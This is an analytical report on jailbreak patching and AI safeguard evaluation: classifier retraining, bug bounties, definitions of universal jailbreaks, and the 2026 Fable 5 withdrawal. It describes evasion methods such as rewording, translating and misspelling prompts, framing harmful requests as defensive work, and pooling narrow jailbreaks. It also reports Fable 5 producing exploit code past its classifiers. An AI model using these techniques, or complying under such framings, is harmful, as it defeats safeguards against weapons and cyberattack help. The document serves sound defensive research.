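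Staff then reproduce the jailbreak to confirm that it works, which requires a clear failure by the model. *PatchBench* (2026) is a test set for a different kind of repair, which alters a model's internal activity instead of a classifier. It includes only cases in which a model gave usable harmful help, because it is hard to tell from a vague answer whether a repair has removed the behaviour.

A single post gives a classifier little to learn from, so the developer has a language model write many variants of the jailbreak, applied to other harmful requests. The developer then retrains the classifier on these variants mixed with harmless requests. Before release, staff check that the new version stops the attack, still stops older ones, and doesn't block too many ordinary users.

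The most detailed published timings are in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It describes the system that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used since April 2026 to update the classifier it sells. Staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and gathering at least 30 examples. Language models then take five hours to write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and three hours to check them. Training takes six hours. The whole update takes 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs an extra round of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. Sangfor releases the new version only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score counts both missed attacks and false alarms.

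In two months this system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples handle poorly. Staff took over after the system failed twice. These results are impressive, but some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the 15 threats were not all jailbreaks. Of the six threats the paper describes in detail, three were kinds of forbidden content the classifier had not been trained to block, such as help with gambling. The system also can't yet handle attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

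The 16 hours start when staff confirm the threat, so they leave out any time that attackers had already been using it, which may be longer than the 16 hours. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that updates itself when it detects unfamiliar requests and typically needed only two training updates to adapt to a new wave of attacks. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on their six threats, it never adapted to two of them, because the requests looked ordinary and didn't trigger an update.

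Anthropic's timings also suggest that training a new classifier is the quickest part of a fix. According to the company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), making a classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, but releasing it can take days. Anthropic expected many fixes to take one to ten days overall, and those that require a new kind of defence to take weeks or months.

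### One text, its paraphrases and the technique behind it

The narrowest patch blocks one exact prompt. A broader one also blocks paraphrases of it, and the broadest blocks the underlying technique, even in prompts that share none of the original wording. Blocking one exact prompt stops a novice who can only paste it, but not someone who can reword it, which is why FAR.AI's testers adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them.

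Shen and colleagues tested the effect of early patches by trying the same 2023 jailbreaks on three successive versions of GPT-3.5 and measuring how many prohibited questions each version answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak from the large clusters | Best from the large clusters | Best from the small clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 100% |
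| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 87% |

The June update made almost no difference, although some of these prompts had been public for months. By November, 39 of the 55 prompts from the large clusters worked less than 10% of the time. When the researchers combined these 39 prompts with harmless questions, such as a simple sum, the model still refused. Shen and colleagues therefore suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. This safeguard seems to have reacted to the jailbreak text rather than the request, which would also explain why the model answered as many prohibited questions as before when they were asked without a jailbreak.

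Three prompts from the small clusters still worked more than 80% of the time in November. A developer who patches the most popular jailbreaks first would leave prompts like these working, and a novice who searched long enough could find one.

The researchers then used software to reword, translate or misspell the prompts that the November version resisted. The average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best prompt's rate rose from 48% to as much as 86%. Finding an altered version that beat the original usually took fewer than ten tries. So the safeguard stopped people who pasted the famous prompts unchanged, but often failed against anyone who used a program to vary them.

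A year later, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole technique after seeing it once. The researchers took one successful example of each of six known attack methods, had a language model write 1,000 variants per method, and used the variants to build five kinds of defence. The best, a retrained input classifier, cut the success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks that used the same methods, and more than 15-fold for modified versions of the methods that it had not been trained on.

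One of the other defences, a filter that looked for patterns in the text, did nearly as well as the classifier against the original methods but noticeably worse against the modified ones, as one would expect of a defence tied to wording. Across both kinds of attack, the classifier let through about 12% when it trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it also trained on the variants.

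In this experiment, however, the researchers chose the modifications in advance. A real attacker can repeatedly test prompts on a patched system and keep whatever works. Peng and colleagues also warn that someone who knows how the defence learns might design attacks around it. Anthropic ran a similar test with about 16,000 prompts that human red-teamers had written. When it trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half, the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Human attacks are a more realistic test, but the red-teamers wrote these against an older system, so they couldn't adapt to the new classifier.

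To test how well a patch blocks variants of a jailbreak, Clymer and colleagues suggest editing one working jailbreak in several ways and giving each version to a different tester. The developer can measure how much each tester gets from the model before patching stops them. This gives a better estimate than waiting for the red team to find several jailbreaks, which may take a long time if the safeguards are good.

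Replacing the model can also disable posted jailbreaks, even if nobody was trying to patch them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that only 151 of 3,212 prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model tested. A prompt that was reliable on one model was less likely to be reliable on another built from a different base model. But a new model could be vulnerable to prompts that failed on the old one, so developers have to retest jailbreaks they thought they had dealt with.

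### Keeping up from week to week

Developers have to keep patching because the jailbreaks in circulation change. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured how quickly a classifier for detecting jailbreaks goes out of date. Privacy restrictions kept the researchers from testing on companies' real traffic, so they used archived votes from the JailbreakChat website to simulate which jailbreaks people would have used each day from late February to late December 2023.

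Half of the simulated users were novices, who picked popular jailbreaks. If jailbreak i had v_i more upvotes than downvotes, a novice picked it with probability:

v_i ÷ (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_m)

where m is the number of jailbreaks on the site with a positive score. If three prompts had scores of 60, 30 and 10, a novice would pick the top one 60% of the time. The other half were experienced users, who favoured the prompts that were gaining votes fastest. This produced 3,000 jailbreak attempts. The researchers added about 900 from other sources, mainly the collection by Shen and colleagues, and 19,650 harmless requests from real chatbot users.

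A detector trained on the first month of this data and not updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained it every week on new requests that the previous version had labelled as harmful or harmless. With the false-alarm rate held at 0.1%, or one harmless request in 1,000, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, and using human labels instead did no better.

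Jailbreaks changed slowly enough that last week's detector could still recognise nearly all of this week's. This kept the detector from getting worse as it trained on its own labels, which could easily have reinforced its mistakes. It did less well with a smaller first training set. When that set covered one week instead of a month, the detector that labelled its own data caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for one trained on human labels.

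These figures probably overstate how well the detector would work against today's attackers. The data are from 2023 and cover only jailbreaks that fit in a single message, and the study assumes attackers don't adapt to the detector. The 3,000 simulated attempts came from only 76 prompts, each used about 40 times on average with different harmful requests attached, so the detector was often recognising text it had already seen. That is a fair test of a defence against novices who paste popular posts, but it shows little about how the detector would handle someone who writes a new prompt.

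The retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods that were not in the data. The researchers' second system, called active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. Active monitoring starts from answers that look harmful. It separates the jailbreak from the request, attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, and raises an alarm if the jailbreak produces at least five different kinds of harm. It raises too many false alarms to be used for retraining a detector automatically, but it could alert staff to a jailbreak that nobody has posted. By design, it misses jailbreaks that work for only one kind of request.

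### How long a developer can afford to take

Whether a patch arrives in time depends on how long the harmful project takes. Clymer and colleagues build their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, around this point. They start with a "time-cost curve", p(t), which gives a novice's chance of success after t days of work. They combine it with f(t), which describes how long novices are willing to keep going. If there are a attempts a year and each success does damage D, the expected yearly harm is:

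a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across novices with different amounts of patience. Safeguards lower this average because each novice must also spend time E(r) evading them, which stretches the curve. The risk the AI system adds is the expected harm with the system minus the expected harm without it.

Suppose ten novices a year attempt a project that takes 60 days with an unprotected model, and 10% of those who finish succeed. If half the novices would persist for 60 days, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5 a year. If evading safeguards takes another 60 days and only one novice in ten would persist for 120 days, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year. A public universal jailbreak removes the extra 60 days, so the number would eventually return to 0.5.

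Risk would take time to rise again after a jailbreak, and Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to estimate the delay. Simulated novices begin their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working entirely. Novices who are partway through keep their progress and continue as fast as they would with an unprotected model. Averaged over many runs, the risk took three months to climb past the developer's threshold. A developer who reacts within one month would therefore be in time, even if no patch worked and the only remedy was to restrict access to the model.

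The three months come from example inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call their one-month deadline arbitrary. They also say the argument fails for harm that takes only a few days or a few requests. The delay starts on the day the jailbreak appears, so a developer who notices it after ten weeks has less than a month left. For this reason, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the same work, stresses that the developer needs to measure risk continuously after release.

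The simulation also assumes that attempts are independent, which matters little for average harm. But it leaves out the ways novices can help one another. Someone who gets good answers can post them, and patching the jailbreak won't stop other people from using those answers, since they don't need a jailbreak or even the AI model to do so.

Another assumption is that a public jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when they start. That seems doubtful, since news that a model will now help could tempt people who would never have begun. Suppose risk starts at 1 and rises by 1 each month after the jailbreak appears, reaching the threshold of 4 in three months. If publicity tripled the rate of increase, risk would reach the threshold in one month and the developer would have no margin left.

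This objection probably overstates the danger for long projects. Newcomers start with nothing, so in the example above they would each need 60 days of work to succeed, and a patch after 30 days would interrupt them halfway. But they could finish a one-week project well before a one-month deadline. The objection is therefore strongest for short projects, where Clymer and colleagues already say the safety case is weak.

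The model also assumes that novices make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from making more, and this may be its most important assumption. A novice who expects a patch has good reason to hurry. Someone who needs 100 answers and would normally ask for ten a day could try to get them all in an afternoon, and a patch the next morning would then stop only the follow-up questions.

Follow-up questions matter when a difficult project goes wrong. Anthropic expects that people without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It isn't certain, because someone might quickly get a detailed plan and carry it out without the model. Bans and limits on the number of requests make it harder to collect everything before the jailbreak is patched.

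The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's May 2025 forecast that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. If one appeared every 30 days, the company would have to fix each within three to six days to meet the forecast. Somebody who needed steady advice would then be locked out at least 80% of the time, but somebody who could get everything in one session would only have to wait for a day when a jailbreak worked.

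### Does publicity help novices more than the developer?

Posting a jailbreak gives it to novices and tells the developer it exists. One way to compare the two effects is to multiply the number of malicious users by the number of days the jailbreak works.

Suppose three criminals share a private jailbreak and the developer takes 200 days to discover it, for a total of 600 user-days. If somebody instead posts it on the first day, 60 novices can use it, as in the earlier worked example. The total is then 300 user-days if the developer patches it after five days, 600 after ten days, and 1,800 after 30 days. In this example, publicity reduces misuse only if the patch takes less than ten days, and ten days is the slow end of Anthropic's range for ordinary fixes.

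Counting user-days makes sense when the user needs continued help. If one day is enough to do the damage, the public jailbreak has enabled 60 people to do it and the private one three, however quickly the patch arrives. Fast patching can therefore make a public jailbreak fairly harmless for long projects, but not for short ones. In both cases, a confidential report is better than sharing the jailbreak publicly or privately, if the developer acts on it, because it alerts the developer without helping anyone do damage.

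The crowd of harmless users also makes a public jailbreak easier to notice. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid patching works better if people try a jailbreak on mild requests, such as getting the model to swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous. This is likely with a popular jailbreak, because most people who try it are hobbyists. Their attempts leave many examples in the developer's logs, while a careful criminal who uses a private jailbreak a few times leaves very few.

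A patch most affects people who can't adapt a prompt. The post usually stays online after the jailbreak stops working, and a skilled reader can learn the technique from it and write a new version. A novice who can only paste prompts has to wait for someone to post one that works. For a while, patching leaves many novices with only their own skill to rely on, like lone attackers. It doesn't protect other companies' models on which the same jailbreak still works.

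### The cost in wrongly blocked requests

The developer could stop nearly every variant by blocking anything that resembles a jailbreak, but this would also block more harmless requests from ordinary users. In Anthropic's test, the classifier that cut attacks to 0.53% also raised the share of harmless questions blocked on a set of advanced biology problems from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks it could reduce this by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology. Discussing Fable 5's restrictions on developing advanced AI models, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats.

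Even a tiny false-alarm rate affects many people on a popular service. Suppose a service handles 100 million harmless requests and 10,000 jailbreak attempts a day. A detector as good as the weekly retrained one in *JailbreaksOverTime* would catch 9,970 of the attempts and wrongly flag 100,000 harmless requests. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real, so the developer could not reasonably ban everyone who set one off. Each patch that raised the false-alarm rate by 0.01 percentage points would block another 10,000 harmless requests a day, so 15 such patches would block another 150,000.

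Patching doesn't have to increase false alarms, though. Ming and colleagues found that Sangfor's original classifier blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play requests, apparently because it treated an unfamiliar style as a sign of harm. After they trained it on both harmful and harmless role-play, it blocked only 1.7% and still caught nearly 98% of the harmful requests. The choice of training examples also mattered in their gambling test, where a classifier trained only on new examples that the old one had found difficult blocked 8.8% of harmless requests, compared with 1.5% when the training included some easy ones.

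Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive for users. Anthropic passes blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, including those flagged by the classifier it added after the reported bypass.

### Copies that no patch reaches

Developers can't recall or patch private copies of an open-weight model. A jailbreak that works on such a copy will work for as long as somebody keeps the file, so a novice has no reason to hurry and can ask follow-up questions for years.

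New versions don't always include a patch either, as FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed.

Open-weight models can also make patching harder for hosted ones. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. They can search on their own computers and try the hosted model only once they have a promising jailbreak, so its developer loses the early warning that failed attempts would have given. This probably works more often when the two models are closely related, since jailbreaks carry over less well between different base models.

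Extra safety training before release is only a partial answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that such training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's underlying abilities without removing them, so a little further training can bring them back. The paper proposes filtering the training data instead, but the developer has to do that before training the model, so it can't be a response to a jailbreak posted later.

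## What is a universal jailbreak, and is it the right test of failure?

A public jailbreak is more worrying if it unblocks many requests than if it unblocks one, so developers often judge their strongest safeguards by whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry has non-universal jailbreaks, and that it had aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce. That aim is sensible if each attacker has only one jailbreak, but it is less reassuring if attackers can combine narrow jailbreaks that different people have found.

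### What counts as universal

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed reasons for its definition. It calls a jailbreak universal if the jailbreak reliably gets past safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and produces detailed, specific answers. The definition is based on a non-expert who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That person has many questions and needs good answers to nearly all of them, and the answers have to be reliable because the person can't check the science.

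OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak through its contest rules. The top prize in the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required a single prompt that, in a new chat, got answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions without triggering moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept these conditions but cut the questions from ten to five.

An example shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose a tester adds the same text to 20 harmful requests about biology, 20 about explosives and 20 about cyberattacks. The model answers 17 of the biology requests, 4 about explosives and 6 about cyberattacks. Its answers contain about 60% of the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

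| Source | What makes a jailbreak universal | Does the invented one count? |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | An automatic or trivial rewriting of a question that gets the same answer as unrestricted access | No. It fails on 33 requests, and the other answers lose detail |
| *JailbreaksOverTime* | A prefix that works with any harmful request | No. It fails on 33 requests |
| Timm and colleagues | A success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains | Yes. It reaches 85% in biology |
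| Sharma and colleagues | Reliable, highly detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in one domain | Doubtful. 85% may be enough, but the answers lose detail |
| Anthropic, on Fable 5 | One technique unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours | Probably, at least within biology |
| CNAS | The same added text works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains | Yes. It works on 27 requests in three domains |
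| OpenAI | One prompt gets every contest question answered without triggering moderation | Probably not. The chance is 44% with five biology questions and 20% with ten |

The chances in the last row are for a hypothetical jailbreak that has an 85% chance of succeeding on each question, independently of the others, and never triggers moderation. Its chance of succeeding on every question is 0.85^5 with five questions and 0.85^10 with ten. Halving the number of questions therefore more than doubles the chance that the same jailbreak counts as universal.

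The quality of the answers can matter as much as their number. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how two ways of evading classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's performance on difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would get about 25%. Even if both methods unblock every request, neither is universal under Clymer and colleagues' definition, because the answers are much worse than an unrestricted model's. A tester who checked only whether the model complied could call both universal.

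The definitions also differ on what an attacker must be able to reuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* and CNAS describe text that stays the same across requests. Clymer and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues, also include automated methods, which could write a new prompt for each request. Under these broader definitions, an attacker could have a universal jailbreak without any single prompt worth posting, and other people would need a copy of the program that writes the prompts.

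### Why universal jailbreaks are worth sharing

People who want different things can use the same universal jailbreak. Many of the jailbreaks on the JailbreakChat website ended with a placeholder, which users replaced with their own request without changing anything else. *JailbreaksOverTime* points out that a single-purpose jailbreak can't be reused or shared for other purposes. Finding one takes the same kind of work, but fewer people can use the result.

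Suppose 60 novices can use a public jailbreak, and three of them want help with each of 20 tasks. A universal jailbreak could help all 60, while a jailbreak for one task could help only three. But demand is unlikely to be so even. If 30 of them wanted help with ransomware, a jailbreak that worked only for ransomware could help half the group. The number of tasks a jailbreak unblocks is therefore only a rough guide to how many people it helps.

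A universal jailbreak also spares someone with a long project from having to find a new jailbreak at each step. This is the main reason Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks, and it would apply even if nobody shared them. If a safeguard left only narrow jailbreaks, a lone attacker would have to find a new one every few questions. Whether a crowd would face the same difficulty depends on how well its members' narrow jailbreaks combine.

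### How Anthropic tested its classifiers

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks. The company writes a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate training examples for input and output classifiers. The constitution allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months, and about 183 actively took part. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An AI grader checked each answer against a list of expected details, and the answer counted if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90%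 confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six even with all their reports combined. But the prototype was too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

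In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a demonstration system into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days.

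Anthropic decided that only one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's method borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two had detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's criteria. Anthropic later summed up the result as one universal jailbreak.

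That count is useful for judging how many methods other people could easily have copied. But all four participants had the answers, and a person planning an attack wouldn't care whether one method or eight had produced them. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and because the company didn't update the classifiers during the week.

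For the next generation, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems using eight questions each. They called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it got a system to answer at least six questions with half the detail of an unrestricted model. The last column of the table shows how many jailbreaks got answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
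| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that judges answers together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. Testers had also found no universal jailbreak in the 2025 prototype, although CNAS describes the later result as the first time Anthropic's method had achieved zero. The advance was getting this result with a system that flagged only 0.05% of ordinary requests, so few legitimate users would notice it.

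Finding no universal jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence of improvement. Attackers found four in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average, and the older system would have a 32% chance of producing none. The fall in high-risk jailbreaks is somewhat better evidence, since the older rate would give one or none only about 12% of the time. These comparisons are rough because the questions and prizes also changed between tests.

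The result for the two-stage version depended heavily on who did the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme got answers to all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside it did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Automated attacks have since succeeded against classifiers of this kind.

The result also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues write that a universal jailbreak works on "a majority" of the target questions. They credit this definition to Sharma and colleagues, who wrote "the vast majority". The high-risk jailbreak for the final version answered at least six of the eight questions, which made it universal by the looser definition. Anthropic's test required all eight, so Anthropic could still report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

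Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, raised a related objection to the 2025 test. He was disappointed that the goal was a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic collected such partial results and paid participants according to how many questions they got the model to answer. But readers can easily miss those results when the headline is that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

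OpenAI's 2025 contest went further and offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts, and $25,000 for doing it with one. The 2026 terms mention no separate prize for using several prompts, only smaller awards for "partial wins" at the company's discretion. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000, again for a universal jailbreak. People who can answer every question with several narrow jailbreaks are now less certain to be paid.

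### What narrow jailbreaks cover together

Someone who read all 113 reports from Anthropic's first contest could have collected answers to all ten questions, although no single report contained all ten. At least four reports contained answers to the hardest question with half the detail of an unrestricted model's, and more than 30 contained answers to the easiest.

The collected answers would probably have been less useful than this suggests. Sharma and colleagues think many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grader, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details. But the contest shows how a safeguard can pass a test for universal jailbreaks even when a group of attackers, between them, get answers to every question in the test.

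Suppose that each narrow jailbreak unblocks any given task in a plan with a 20% chance, independently of the others. The share of tasks that k jailbreaks cover together is then, on average:

1 − 0.8^k

A plan usually needs more than a high average success rate across its tasks, because one missing step may stop it. For a plan with ten tasks, the chance that k jailbreaks cover all of them is (1 − 0.8^k)^10.

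| Narrow jailbreaks | Average share of tasks covered | Chance of covering all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | almost zero |
| 5 | 67% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 32% |
| 20 | 99% | 89% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99% |

Ten narrow jailbreaks cover most of the work but usually leave at least one gap. With 20, the attacker can probably get help with every part of the plan. If the developer in this example blocks half of the 20, average coverage falls only from 99% to 89%, but the chance of covering the whole plan falls from 89% to 32%.

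Sharma and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that their safeguards would greatly reduce the risk from long projects. Based on their most successful participant, they assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a plan is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But if attackers pool their answers, and their successes are independent, the chance rises to 17% for two attackers and 90% for five. A safeguard that would almost always stop one such attacker from getting a full set of answers would therefore rarely stop a group of five.

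### How much do they overlap?

Both calculations assume that jailbreaks succeed independently of each other. But some requests are harder to unblock than others, so different jailbreaks tend to unblock the same easy ones.

Suppose each jailbreak has a 38% chance of unblocking any one of the easy tasks, which make up half the plan, and a 2% chance for each of the well-guarded tasks in the other half. The average chance is still 20%, but ten jailbreaks now cover only 59% of the tasks on average, compared with 89% when every task has a 20% chance. Twenty jailbreaks cover 67% instead of 99%, and the chance that they cover all ten tasks falls from 89% to 0.4%. Developers can therefore defend against a crowd without making every request equally hard to unblock, and protecting a few steps that the attacker can't do without may be enough.

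Maple and colleagues studied variants of a single jailbreak method, and their results provide a way to measure the overlap. They define "union coverage" as the share of harmful test requests that at least one variant unblocks. They also report each variant's success rate, so one can calculate what the union coverage would have been if the variants had worked independently and compare it with the actual figure.

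| Model and variants tested | Best single variant | Union if independent | Actual union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, three prompt templates | 69% | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three prompt templates | 75% | 96% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 36 variants of another method | 52% | 96% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 36 variants of another method | 17% | 64% | 43% |

In every case, the variants together covered less than they would have if they were independent. For the three templates, the difference was only a few percentage points. The overlap mattered most on Llama-3.1-8B, the hardest of these models to jailbreak. If that pattern continues, overlap will matter even more for the best-defended commercial models, and simple coverage calculations will be too pessimistic.

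These are only four cases, though, and all three models are small. The variants also came from the same method, whereas jailbreaks from different people might have less in common and so overlap less. Part of each union may come from repeated tries, since a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time.

No comparable measurement of overlap between jailbreaks exists for the strongest models, but there is some evidence about overlap between the models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested 7,826 harmful requests on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful. The strongest automated attack worked on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1.

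The three models had largely different weaknesses. Opus 4.8 was weaker on exploit development and ransomware, Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation and white-collar crime, and Fable 5 on misinformation. An attacker could therefore combine models as well as jailbreaks, sending each request to the model most likely to answer it. But the gain would be limited, because even if no request had succeeded on more than one model, the three together would have answered only 22% of the requests. The requests also ranged from child abuse to copyright infringement, so this figure doesn't show how much of any particular dangerous plan an attacker could complete.

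Franco's results also suggest that most of the jailbreaks that still work on these models are narrow. Fixed disguises, which anyone could apply to any request, worked at most 0.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, in about 47,000 attempts on each. Nearly all the successes came from prompts that an attacking model had written for one request. Posting such a prompt would help only people with the same request, unless the finder also shared the program that wrote it.

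### Why a collection is harder to use than one jailbreak

A collection of narrow jailbreaks, even one with full coverage, is harder for a novice to use than a universal jailbreak. Suppose someone needs ten answers and has a large collection of narrow jailbreaks, each with a 20% chance of working on the next request. If every failure carries a 10% chance of a ban, the chance of getting all ten answers on one account is 3.5%. With a universal jailbreak that works 85% of the time, the chance is 84%.

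A list stating which requests each jailbreak unblocks could remove most of this difference, because a reader could go straight to the right one and avoid most of the failures. Voting sites such as JailbreakChat sorted prompts by how well they worked in general, which is simpler than matching each prompt to a request. The list would also need constant maintenance, because any patch could stop a listed jailbreak from working.

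A missing step matters less if the attacker can fill it another way. A textbook or an uncensored open-weight model may be enough for an easy step, and some plans have more than one route to the same result. A missing step matters much more if it depends on rare expertise, which is also the kind of help a developer would try hardest to block. A coverage figure that gives every request the same weight can't distinguish these cases. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing with the questions that a malicious person would need answered.

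In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic notes that a broad technique is more likely to cover all the steps of a harmful plan. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets zero for breadth, but reviewers may raise a jailbreak's overall rating if it "links together" with other unresolved findings to create a materially greater risk. They can do this only if they know about the other findings, which may be difficult when different people hold them or have reported them to different companies.

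### When people share the answers

A crowd can also share the answers its jailbreaks produce, so readers don't have to jailbreak anything themselves. The crowd then needs only one success per question, however many people want the answer. If participants in Anthropic's contest had published their answers, a reader could have assembled the set from them.

People may be less willing to post dangerous answers than jailbreaks. Many hobbyists enjoy showing that they got past a safeguard but don't want to publish instructions for a weapon, and forums may remove such posts. Separate answers may also be incompatible, because one may depend on equipment or materials that another rules out, and a novice who can't judge the science might not notice. Someone whose attempt goes wrong will have questions that nobody has asked before. Shared answers are therefore more useful for standard problems than when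 someone needs help that fits their own circumstances.

Finding a universal jailbreak is good evidence that a safeguard has failed, because one post could then help many people with many tasks, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that the safeguard works. Clymer and colleagues measure how many harmful requests each red-teamer gets answered as they spend more time, rather than relying on a yes-or-no test. They grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards), so narrow jailbreaks and incomplete answers count towards the result. But they draw a separate curve for each red-teamer. If two red-teamers each got a different half of the requests answered, each curve would reach only half, even though together they had got every request answered.

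## How serious is a narrow jailbreak that others can copy?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 because of a report of a narrow jailbreak. No tester had found a universal one by then. Officials, Anthropic and outside security experts then argued in public about how dangerous the narrow jailbreak was, and within three weeks there were two proposals for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

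### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers find them. It released Fable 5 to the general public, with classifiers meant to block dangerous help with cyberattacks. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

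Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read their report at Anthropic's request, gives the fullest public description of it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied with one framed as ordinary defensive work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

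Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Accounts differ on how he came to do so. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned it on a scheduled call with the White House about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article, quotes a source who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Officials may already have been looking for a reason to act. *The week that changed AI* cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos.

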